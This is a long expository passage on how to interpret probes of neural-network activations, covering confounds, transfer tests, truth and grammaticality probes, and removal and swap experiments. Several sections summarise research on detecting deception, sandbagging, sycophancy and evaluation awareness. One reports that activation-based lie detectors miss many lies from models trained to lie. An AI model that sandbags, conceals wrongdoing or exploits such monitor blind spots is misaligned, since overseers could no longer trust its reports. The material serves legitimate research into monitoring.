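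For example, suppose an activation is always 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the confound, but by chance its average is 0.48 in one group and 0.52 in the other. The correction subtracts each group's average, so the first group's values become −0.48 and 0.52, and the second group's become −0.52 and 0.48. The exact value now identifies the group. No single threshold separates the groups, so a linear probe on this activation cannot separate them, but a nonlinear probe may be able to. ReLU outputs are often exactly zero, so the correction could leave the same kind of trace in them.

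Subhnil and colleagues use a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They apply the correction to the probe's score instead of the activations, regressing out five variables, including the solution's length and the problem's difficulty. This leaves only one number to correct, but it has the same limitation as every other version of the method. If longer solutions are wrong more often, removing length also removes some evidence of error, so a low corrected score does not show that the property is missing.

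Snoek and colleagues point out that adding the confound to the probe's inputs does not control for it, because the score then includes whatever the confound contributes. Conditional probing with the confound as the baseline avoids this by measuring only the gain from adding the activations.

### Can a list of controls single out one property?

Logically, a probe's score cannot prove that the probe found the named property rather than a correlated one. For any property, one can define another that agrees with it on every example collected so far but differs elsewhere, so scores on those examples cannot distinguish the two. Further controls only add examples, and one can define another such property for the larger set. Some pairs of properties always vary together in realistic data. In ordinary English text, for example, the number of spaces in a sentence rises with the number of words, so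 no collection of normal sentences would show which of them a probe had found.

But this argument applies to every measurement, and most of the rival properties it produces are contrived. The ones worth worrying about are those a probe could easily extract, such as the source of Devbunova's prompts. Ruling out one often reveals another. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes with outlines showing where the car was in each image, the probes relied less on roads but more on shiny metal, which is also only correlated with cars. A finite list of controls therefore supports a comparative claim, such as that a probe separates evaluation prompts from users' messages even when format and length are the same, but doesn't establish which of the remaining differences the probe detects.

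Random assignment does better because it doesn't require a list of the correlated properties to control for. To test whether activations reveal that a model has seen a text, an experimenter who controls the training can randomly choose which texts to include. The included and excluded texts can then differ in topic, style, difficulty and any other property, measured or not, only by chance. *Excess Separability* describes this as the only exact way to build a comparison set. However, it works only for properties that an experimenter can assign. Truth can't be randomly assigned to a given statement, because making a true statement false means changing what it says.

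Random assignment also can't rule out correlated properties that the named property itself causes. For example, a model trained on a question is more likely to answer it correctly. If the activations come from after the answer, a probe meant to detect whether the model was trained on the question might instead detect whether the model represents the answer as correct. *Excess Separability* therefore requires activations from before the answer appears. Even these could reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly, which training on the question also changes.

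## Testing a probe on a different kind of input

For truth, grammaticality and most other properties that nobody can assign at random, the usual test is transfer. The experimenter trains a probe on one kind of input and then, without changing its weights, scores it on another. Two properties that are correlated in one dataset are often not correlated in a dataset built differently, and a probe that relied on the wrong property then fails. Devbunova's first probe, for example, classified none of the free-form lines from MuTual as "evaluation".

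Suppose a probe $g$ trained on dataset $D$ beats the best constant guess on fresh examples from another dataset $D'$. Then a single function of the activations predicts the property in both datasets, so whatever $g$ detects takes a similar form in both. A new probe trained on $D'$ could also show that the representation encodes the property there, but only transfer shows that the same function works for both datasets. To interpret $g$'s score on $D'$, one also needs the score of a probe trained on $D'$, since the property may be harder to predict there.

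Transfer tests differ in how much they change the input. The examples below are for a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France".

| What is new in the test | Example | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the examples | Other cities | Any confound in the training data |
| Words or topics | Chemical elements | Cues that the sentence form preserves |
| Sentence form | "Paris is not in France" | Habits of whoever built the dataset |
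| Dataset or language | Claims that other researchers collected | Properties that accompany truth everywhere |

The rows are only roughly in order of difficulty. A new topic in an old template can be an easier test than a single added word, as it was for truth probes.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five topics, they took facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by inserting the value from another row. ChatGPT wrote the sixth set, which consisted of general scientific facts and their opposites. Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear probe on five topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. Because the probe had not been trained on the test topic, learning which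 atomic numbers go with which elements would not help it classify sentences about cities.

Classifiers trained on activations from OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, had an average accuracy of 71 percent at the best of five layers. Accuracy was 81 percent for cities and for companies, but only 62 percent for elements and 61 percent for animals. On a Llama 2 model, the average was 83 percent. The same kind of classifier averaged 54 percent when trained on BERT's vectors for the sentences, so not every language model's sentence vectors would supply whatever carried over between topics.

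However, a true sentence in these tables pairs things that belong together, such as hydrogen and the number 1, and a false one pairs things that don't. A probe that detected only this association could pass the test on every table-based topic. Negation separates truth from association, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though it pairs things that belong together.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another by Burns and colleagues (2022), which looks for a truth direction without labels. They used LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. They found that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". According to *Truth is Universal*, the two found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated ones. Levinstein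 and Herrmann added that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed that two features explain the effect, one for truth and one for close association. The effect is easy to calculate for a mass-mean probe, the kind they recommend. The probe's weight vector is the average true vector minus the average false vector, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and the probe labels a centred vector $h$ true when $\theta \cdot h > 0$.

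Let truth $t$ and association $a$ each be 1 or −1, and let the activations be $h = (s_t t,\; s_a a)$, where $s_t$ and $s_a$ measure how strongly the network represents each. In affirmative statements $a = t$, and in negated ones $a = -t$. The two kinds of statement therefore lead to different weight vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{aff}} = 2(s_t,\; s_a), \qquad \theta_{\text{neg}} = 2(s_t,\; -s_a)$$

On a negated statement, the probe trained on affirmative ones computes

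$$\theta_{\text{aff}} \cdot h = 2(s_t^2 - s_a^2)\,t$$

If association is the stronger feature, the probe gets every negated statement wrong, even though the activations contain a perfect truth feature. If the two are equally strong, the weight vectors are perpendicular and the probe's sum is always zero. If truth is stronger, the probe gets every statement right. Training on equal numbers of both kinds gives $\theta = 2(s_t, 0)$, because association averages to zero.

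Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions are opposite in LLaMA-2-13B, but in LLaMA-2-70B the statements share a common direction. The opposite directions in the smaller model fit the score of 0.07 in Garg's re-examination.

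Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or about the sizes of numbers, with and without their opposites. They tested each probe on all their other true-or-false datasets, including negations, pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and three more varied collections from other researchers. Adding opposites to the training data raised average accuracy. For probes trained on cities, most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, as expected from the calculation above. In the two larger models, probes trained on number statements and their opposites were more than 95 percent accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" with each of three training methods.

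Garg's floor showed that the wording can't explain that result, but the probability the model assigns to the text might. For the Spanish statements, truth correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that the 70-billion-weight model assigns to the statement. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This probability probe was also accurate on the Spanish statements, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

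The negated Spanish statements are a better test, because their truth has a correlation of −0.89 with the probability the model assigns them. A model assigns "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", and for the same reason it assigns false negations higher probabilities than true ones. The probability probe did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, while the truth probes did better on them once their training data included negations. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility. They acknowledge that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

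*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion, that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. It tests truth probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered versions of the statements, and measures how unfamiliar each version is by the model's perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model). Marks and Tegmark's datasets vary in topic and logical form, but nearly all their template statements are clean, short sentences, so success on them is little evidence that a probe would work on unusual phrasing.

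### Leaving a country off the map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a probe might be building a map from features that only indicate which country a place is in. Suppose a model has one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on. A linear probe for latitude could weight each feature by that country's average latitude. It would then put new places in France near the middle of the country and score well, but the map's geometry would have come from the probe's training labels.

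To check, they left a country out of the probe's training data, tested the probe on places there, and repeated this for other countries. They did the same with American states, boroughs of New York City and periods of time. They measured the proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places that the probe puts closer to that place's correct location than it puts the place itself. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column below shows the fraction of the probe's advantage over guessing that remained, $(0.5 - \text{error when left out}) / (0.5 - \text{ordinary error})$, for the largest Llama-2 model.

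| Left out of training | Ordinary error | Error when left out | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| An American state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| A New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| A century of historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 99% |
| A decade of songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 96% |
| A year of news headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 94% |

If the probe had relied only on a separate feature for each country, it would have learned no weight for the missing country and should have done little better than guessing. The actual probe did far better, except on the boroughs, where it had also shown little advantage over text-only predictors. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right spot. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates, and that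 the probe memorises how to convert these into latitude and longitude.

They rightly call this weak evidence. A model could have features for larger regions, such as Latin America, which would roughly locate a missing country even if the model had no finer map. Spelling could also help, since place names in Austria resemble those in Germany. A text-only predictor trained with the same countries left out would show how much of the 78 percent spelling accounts for. Leaving out decades is an easier test, because nearly every missing decade has neighbours on both sides in the training data.

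### Grammar and language proficiency

Two studies from 2026 applied similar tests to properties of language and got opposite results. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted mass-mean probes to 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. They used 40 English datasets, each testing one kind of error, such as "These dogs likes to jump". They fitted a probe to each dataset and tested it on all 40, reading the activations at the sentence's final punctuation mark. They counted a test as a success if the probe beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percent.

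On average, 56 percent of the tests succeeded, ranging from 8 percent in the smallest model to 94 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out tests within the same family of errors lowered the success rate by only about 2 percent, although accuracy was nearly 7 percent higher within a family than across families. In two Llama models, probes fitted to English worked on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese almost as often as probes fitted to each of those languages, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they worked much less often.

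Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were detecting probability instead of grammaticality. They trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability should then have become much less accurate, but the largest loss of accuracy in any model was 3.2 points. Li and Kim then ran the grammaticality probes on datasets that contrast sentences by truth, plausibility or how easy they are to picture. The probes succeeded in only 11 percent of these tests, which is good evidence that they mostly detect something more specific than oddness.

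The shared signal is weak, though. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes were right about English sentences only two-thirds of the time on average. This limits what the transfer tests establish, but mass-mean probes on a single layer are crude, so the models may encode more than these probes detect.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ran 6,049 texts by language learners, in seven languages, through seven models and used probes to predict each writer's proficiency on the European scale, which starts at A1 (beginner). They scored the predictions with a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement with the assigned levels and 0 for chance agreement. A baseline used only essay length, sentence length and word length.

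| Average kappa | Random split | Whole corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline of three lengths | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The texts came from nine collections, each with its own exam tasks and mix of levels. In the Italian collection, 804 of 806 texts are at level B1 or below, while in one of the English collections, 487 of 488 are at B1 or above. If the texts are split at random into training and test sets, a probe could therefore guess the level well by recognising the collection, without detecting anything about proficiency. It could not do this if the test texts came from a collection left out of training.

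The mix of levels explains some of the fall in kappa. A collection with few levels has less variation to predict than a mixture does, which tends to lower kappa even if the typical error stays the same, and the baseline fell too. But the probes' advantage over the baseline shrank by more than two-thirds, so the mix of levels can hardly explain the whole fall. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections. The labels may also have measured somewhat different things, since some collections used the average of three people's ratings and one used the level of the learner's course. In that case, even a perfect representation of what one collection's labels measured would transfer imperfectly to the others.

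### One concept, thirty-six directions

A probe can also fail to transfer when only the prompts used to produce it change. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute such a direction by averaging the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and used all 36 pairings with the same task texts.

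Two directions computed from different tasks but the same pair of framings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. An experimenter who varied only the tasks would have found the direction almost perfectly stable and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the framings. The choice of framings also affected conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the direction's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94.

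A similarity of 0.375 is still far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The framings evidently have something in common, which could be a representation of being tested or only the vocabulary people naturally use to announce a test. The scores can't be used to tell which, because word counts alone separate the 400 test prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Noël claims only that the measurement depends on the prompt, and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

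### Why a failure to transfer does not show absence

In one case from the calculation for negated statements, a probe gets everything wrong even though the activations represent truth perfectly. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe to detect deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios and tested it in other settings. In one, a model reports on its trading and may conceal insider trading. In another, called sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

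They described the activations by their 100 largest principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the role-playing data vary most. They then trained the role-playing probe on only some of these components, chosen in one of two ways. In the first, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would generalise. This method selected 19 components without any data from the new settings. In the second, which represents the best case, a search selected the components that worked best on labelled examples from the new setting, although the probe's weights were still trained on role-playing data. The table gives AUC.

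| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, 19 rated components | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, best components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| New setting's own data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For insider trading, the rated components closed 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best case, $(0.881 - 0.706)/(0.929 - 0.706)$. For sandbagging, they closed 25 percent. The last row shows that the activations distinguished deceptive from honest replies in both settings. The ordinary probe failed because it put much of its weight on components that were useful only in role-playing. Someone who saw only its score of 0.606 might have concluded that the model doesn't encode deception when it sandbags.

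This recovery is limited evidence for a general representation of deception. The best result used labels from the new setting to select components, so those components may separate the replies there for a reason unrelated to deception. Yoo and Skapars tested on examples not used in the selection, which rules out chance but not a confound within the setting. The 19 rated components avoid that problem, but they recovered little for sandbagging.

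Probes can also fail on new inputs for reasons that have little to do with the direction they learned. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of artwork, such as books, out of the training data, the error for release dates rose from 0.159 to 0.271 in the largest model, but the probe still ordered the dates well. Its predictions were mostly shifted by a similar amount, which changing the probe's constant term could largely correct. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs had trouble with long ones, where averaging over all the words dilutes the signal from a harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring words instead did better.

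This distinction matters less when a probe is used for monitoring. *Did You Lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie and on models that were only instructed to lie. Every detector based on activations did much worse on the models trained to lie. Another probe may still be able to detect the lies from those models' activations, but anyone relying on the existing detectors would miss many of them.

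### When every dataset has the same confound

A probe's success on a new dataset is convincing only if the likely confounds differ from those in the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on pairs of identical unfinished facts, one with instructions describing the assistant as honest and the other with instructions describing it as deceptive. On held-out facts, three of the five probes had an AUC of 1.000.

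The best probe reached 0.992 on one new dataset but only 0.706 on another. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the instructions before them differ, so a probe could score well by detecting traces of those instructions in the reply's activations. In the second, the instructions are the same and the replies differ. The score of 0.992 is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects deception itself. Model size may also have contributed to the low score, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached 0.964 on the second dataset with a similar probe on a model with 70 billion weights.

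The same study's sycophancy probes show how to check a particular suspicion with arithmetic. In the training data, a user states a belief, and the reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false one. The other replies are candid, and 29 percent of those also agree, because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the candid replies that disagree, and tie with the rest. Its AUC would be

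$$0.71 + \frac{0.29}{2} = 0.855$$

On held-out examples from the training topics, the best probe scored 0.976, so it had detected more than agreement with the user. On a new topic, arithmetic, the best score was 0.879. The arithmetic examples follow the same template, and if they contain a similar share of honest agreement, a probe that detected only agreement would have scored nearly as well. Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check for this shortcut. Scoring the probe only on replies that agree with the user would test for it, because agreement could not then help the probe tell the replies apart.

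### How wide does transfer have to be?

No number of datasets is enough in itself. What counts is whether the named property and its rivals lead one to expect different results. If a researcher is undecided between the two explanations, a successful test changes the odds by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the probe detects the named property})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the probe detects the rival})}$$

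Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the probe detects text probability instead of truth. On the Spanish statements, either kind of probe should succeed about as reliably, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and ten more datasets of the same kind would barely change the odds. On the negated statements, suppose a probe that detects truth has an 80% chance of success and one that detects text probability has a 10% chance. A single success would then raise even odds to 8 to 1 in favor of truth.

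By this standard, Li and Kim have the better case for their label among the 2026 studies, despite their probes' modest accuracies. They tested many kinds of error, reversed the usual relation between grammar and probability, and checked that the probes mostly failed where grammar was not at issue. That last check is rare, and it addresses a weakness of ordinary transfer tests. A probe that detects general oddness would succeed on every grammaticality dataset, but it would also succeed on datasets where grammar was not at issue. Noël has the weakest case, because changing the framing alone turned the directions by 68 degrees.

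A probe's name should also be no broader than its tests support. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked across topics and, after suitable training, across negation, which makes association and text probability poor explanations of their success. But all their simple true statements are also generally believed, so "true or commonly believed" fits the results as well as "true" does. Testing the probes on popular misconceptions would distinguish the two, provided that the experimenter first established that the model has learned the correct answers. If the model had learned the misconception instead, a probe for what the model represents as true would give the same answer as a probe for common belief.

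## Encoded but not used: from carrying information to representing

A probe's score is computed without the network's output, so even a probe that detects exactly the property it is named for, on every kind of input, can't show that the network uses that property. To study this problem, some researchers train a network on a task where a property is useless and then probe for it, while others change the network's activations and observe the effect on its output.

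### Properties that training gave no reason to use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard collection, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is constant in these pairs, so knowing it can't help a network choose the right answer. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, is singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

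They then froze the networks and trained nonlinear probes on sentences in which the property did vary. No word that reveals the property, such as the main verb, appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising these words could not help. The table gives the results for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. The first figure in each cell is for the LSTM trained on ordinary pairs, and the second is for the LSTM trained with the property held constant. Guessing gives 50 percent.

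| Probe accuracy (%) | Pretrained word vectors | Random initial word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to probe accuracy. The pretrained word vectors supplied much of the signal, especially for tense, but the probes did better than chance even when the networks had learned their word vectors from the inference task alone.

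Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test a property that was certain not to be useful. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter, at a random position, in a randomly chosen half of the strings. A probe could tell from the network's vectors whether a string contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although these did the main task equally well, so a network with spare capacity may keep more information that it doesn't need.

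These experiments show that a representation can contain a property that was useless in training, but they don't quite show that the network ignores that property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences has never learned to treat the present tense the same way, so changing the tense might well change its answer.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found a closer link between extraction and behaviour. They fine-tuned language models on data in which a misleading property often accompanied the one that determined the label, then tested which one the models relied on. How easily a probe could extract each property before fine-tuning, together with how often the training data separated them, helped predict which one the models used. This is compatible with what Ravichander and colleagues found, because ease of extraction can indicate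 which of two useful cues a network will adopt without indicating whether it uses a property that its task does not reward.

### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make its output worse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors at one layer.
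2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, and the probe's weighted sum is now zero for every word.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the network and compare the output with the original.

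The first three steps are known as iterative nullspace projection. For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label.

Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations per word. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it got 94 percent right before they removed any directions. Since removing any large number of directions can hurt performance, they also removed an equal number of random ones for comparison.

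| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted correctly after removal (%) | Same number of random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
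| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes find phrase boundaries easily, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may have finished using it in an earlier layer. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, which suggests that BERT does use it. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions and BERT could hardly have worked with so few left. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, the procedure for dependency labels removed every direction, and accuracy was 4.67 percent, the same as in the random control.

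The kinds of errors BERT made are better evidence than its drop in accuracy. With the target word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. BERT also began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". At 12,700 positions that required a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. Losing the distinction between parts of speech would produce this pattern, and it is not obvious that general damage would.

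Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was close to zero, but with only six properties, it would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The procedure also removed very different numbers of directions for different properties, so the drops in word-prediction accuracy aren't directly comparable. The phrase-boundary result is still enough to show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the network uses the property at that layer.

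A property also need not matter most at the layer where it is easiest to extract. With the word visible, probes recovered the 12 parts of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing them hurt word prediction most at layer 11 of 12. Later layers can also restore a property removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. So if removing a property from an early layer leaves the output intact, the reason may only be that the network recovered the property from the remaining information.

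### Removing too much

The procedure relies on probes to locate the property, so it inherits their tendency to give weight to correlated features. Kumar and colleagues proved what follows from this. Suppose a vector consists of a feature $z_p$ for the property and a feature $z_m$ for the network's main task, and the probe's direction is $(w_p, w_m)$. Removing that direction turns the main-task feature into

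$$z_m' = z_m - w_m(w_p z_p + w_m z_m)$$

If neither weight is zero, the projection mixes some of $z_p$ into the main-task feature. If $w_p$ is zero, the projection damages the main-task feature and leaves the property untouched. They also prove that later projections cannot undo the damage. Each round shortens the vectors as long as the new probe finds a direction that the earlier ones missed and the vectors still vary along it, so enough rounds can delete everything.

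The two-feature example used earlier for the maximum-margin probe shows how this misleads. Half the vectors are $(y, y)$ and half are $(3y, -y)$, where the sign of the first feature gives the property, and the probe weights both features equally. Suppose the correct answer is the sign of the second feature and the network outputs that sign, so it is always right without using the property. Removing the probe's direction turns $(y, y)$ into $(0, 0)$ and $(3y, -y)$ into $(2y, -2y)$. The network now has to guess on half of the examples, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. A new probe can still predict $y$ from the other half, so the procedure continues, and the next round leaves only zeros. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network used the property.

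Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in real classifiers. They trained each classifier on data in which the unwanted property never varied, then applied the removal procedure to the classifier. On their artificial task of detecting number words, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent whatever the correlation between number words and sentence length. On MultiNLI, where the property was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation correlated with the label. On two collections of tweets, where the property was the writer's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

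Stopping the removal early can make the classifier more sensitive to sentence length. When number words and sentence length agreed on 80 percent of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at the seventh round of removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Removing random directions would not reveal this problem, since random directions rarely line up with the main-task feature. Elazar and colleagues used another control that might reveal it. They gave the network the correct labels of the removed property, retrained its output layer, and checked whether its accuracy recovered. In the example with number words, this would expose much of the damage, because sentence length alone could bring accuracy back only to 80 percent. For the 12 parts of speech in BERT, accuracy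 recovered to 97 percent with the word visible, so the removal had probably not destroyed much else that mattered. With the word hidden, accuracy rose to 66 percent, compared with 57 before the removal. This result is harder to interpret, because BERT never had the correct part of speech of a hidden word, and adding it could make up for other losses.

### Removing too little

Many experimenters test whether a network uses a property by removing only the direction of one probe. Jiang shows with a small example why this test fails. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one recovers the property perfectly from the second copy. The network's output collapses if it reads the first copy and stays the same if it reads the second, but the property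 is still there in both cases.

Jiang trained small networks of several kinds on artificial tasks, such as outputting after each digit whether a binary string so far contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity). After removing the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed activations. In one network, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the original, and in another both probes scored 1.000. Removing the one direction had barely affected the networks' answers on parity, which an experimenter might have taken as evidence that the networks didn't use the property.

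Removing directions repeatedly reversed that conclusion. In a transformer trained on parity, Jiang removed about 96 of the 128 directions in the last layer, using probes to choose them, and the network lost 94.5 percent of its advantage over guessing. When Jiang removed the same number of random directions, it lost 0.1 percent. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removing 100 random directions already did great damage, so Jiang compared the networks after removing only 32. The transformer lost 83 percent of its advantage when those directions came from probes and 4 percent when they were random.

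Jiang found an exception in one of several trained copies of Mamba, a type of network that carries a running summary forward instead of looking back at earlier words. After 23 directions were removed from this copy's last layer, a new probe scored 0.514, about the level of guessing, yet the network still solved the parity task. It computed its answers from the changed vectors, so they must still have contained parity in a form that the linear probe could not extract. This is a counterexample to Elazar and colleagues' claim that a network cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

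Removal tests can remove too little or too much. Removing a single direction often leaves the property in place, while removing many may also damage other properties. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether any of the property remains, at least in linear form. Checking for damage to other properties is harder, because the experimenter has to guess which ones the network needs.

### Putting a different value in place

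Instead of deleting a property, an experimenter can replace it. In an activation swap, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in the property, such as "The key" and "The keys". The vector at one layer and position in one run is then overwritten with the corresponding vector from the other run. If the network now prefers "are" to "is" after "The key", the vector carried something that the choice of verb depends on. A common score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the swap reproduces:

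$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{swapped} - \text{original}}{\text{other} - \text{original}}$$

Each term is the network's output score for the other input's correct answer, relative to its score for the original input's correct answer. Jiang swapped activations near the end of a pretrained 24-layer Mamba. The swap recovered 97.5 percent of the difference on parity and 98.4 percent on bracket depth, although removing the probe's direction at the last layer barely reduced the network's performance on either task.

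Swapping a whole vector transfers everything in it. Near the end of a network, the vector almost determines the output, so high recovery is unsurprising and doesn't show that the named property is responsible. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that attributing the effect to one property requires inputs that differ in nothing else, which are hard to find outside simple cases like number or gendered pronouns. Even with such inputs, the experimenter has to assume that the network represents the other input correctly. Swapping only part of a vector is more selective, but it can change the output as expected by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, as happened in work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that Jiang recounts.

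Edits to Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, are harder to explain away. To change the network's record of the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe's output for that square switched to a disc of the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer so that the network would not restore the old board. They then compared the network's predicted legal moves with the moves that were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position on average without the edit, and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding or subtracting the direction for "mine" and "theirs".

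Flipping one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal. Random damage to the activations might lower the network's accuracy, but it would hardly ever produce the correct list of moves for a board that the network was never shown. The edits are also unlikely to work by changing some other property correlated with the state of the square, since some of the edited boards are impossible and the usual correlations break down there. The edits therefore support the claim that the network computes legal moves from its record of the board, which is more specific than any claim a removal test could support.

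### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute before language models became its main subject. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent it. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

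1. Successful decoding shows that a pattern of activity contains information about what the person sees or does.
2. If the brain represents something in such a pattern, there must be a way to decode it.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the way in which neurons read one another's activity, so what it can decode is in a usable format.

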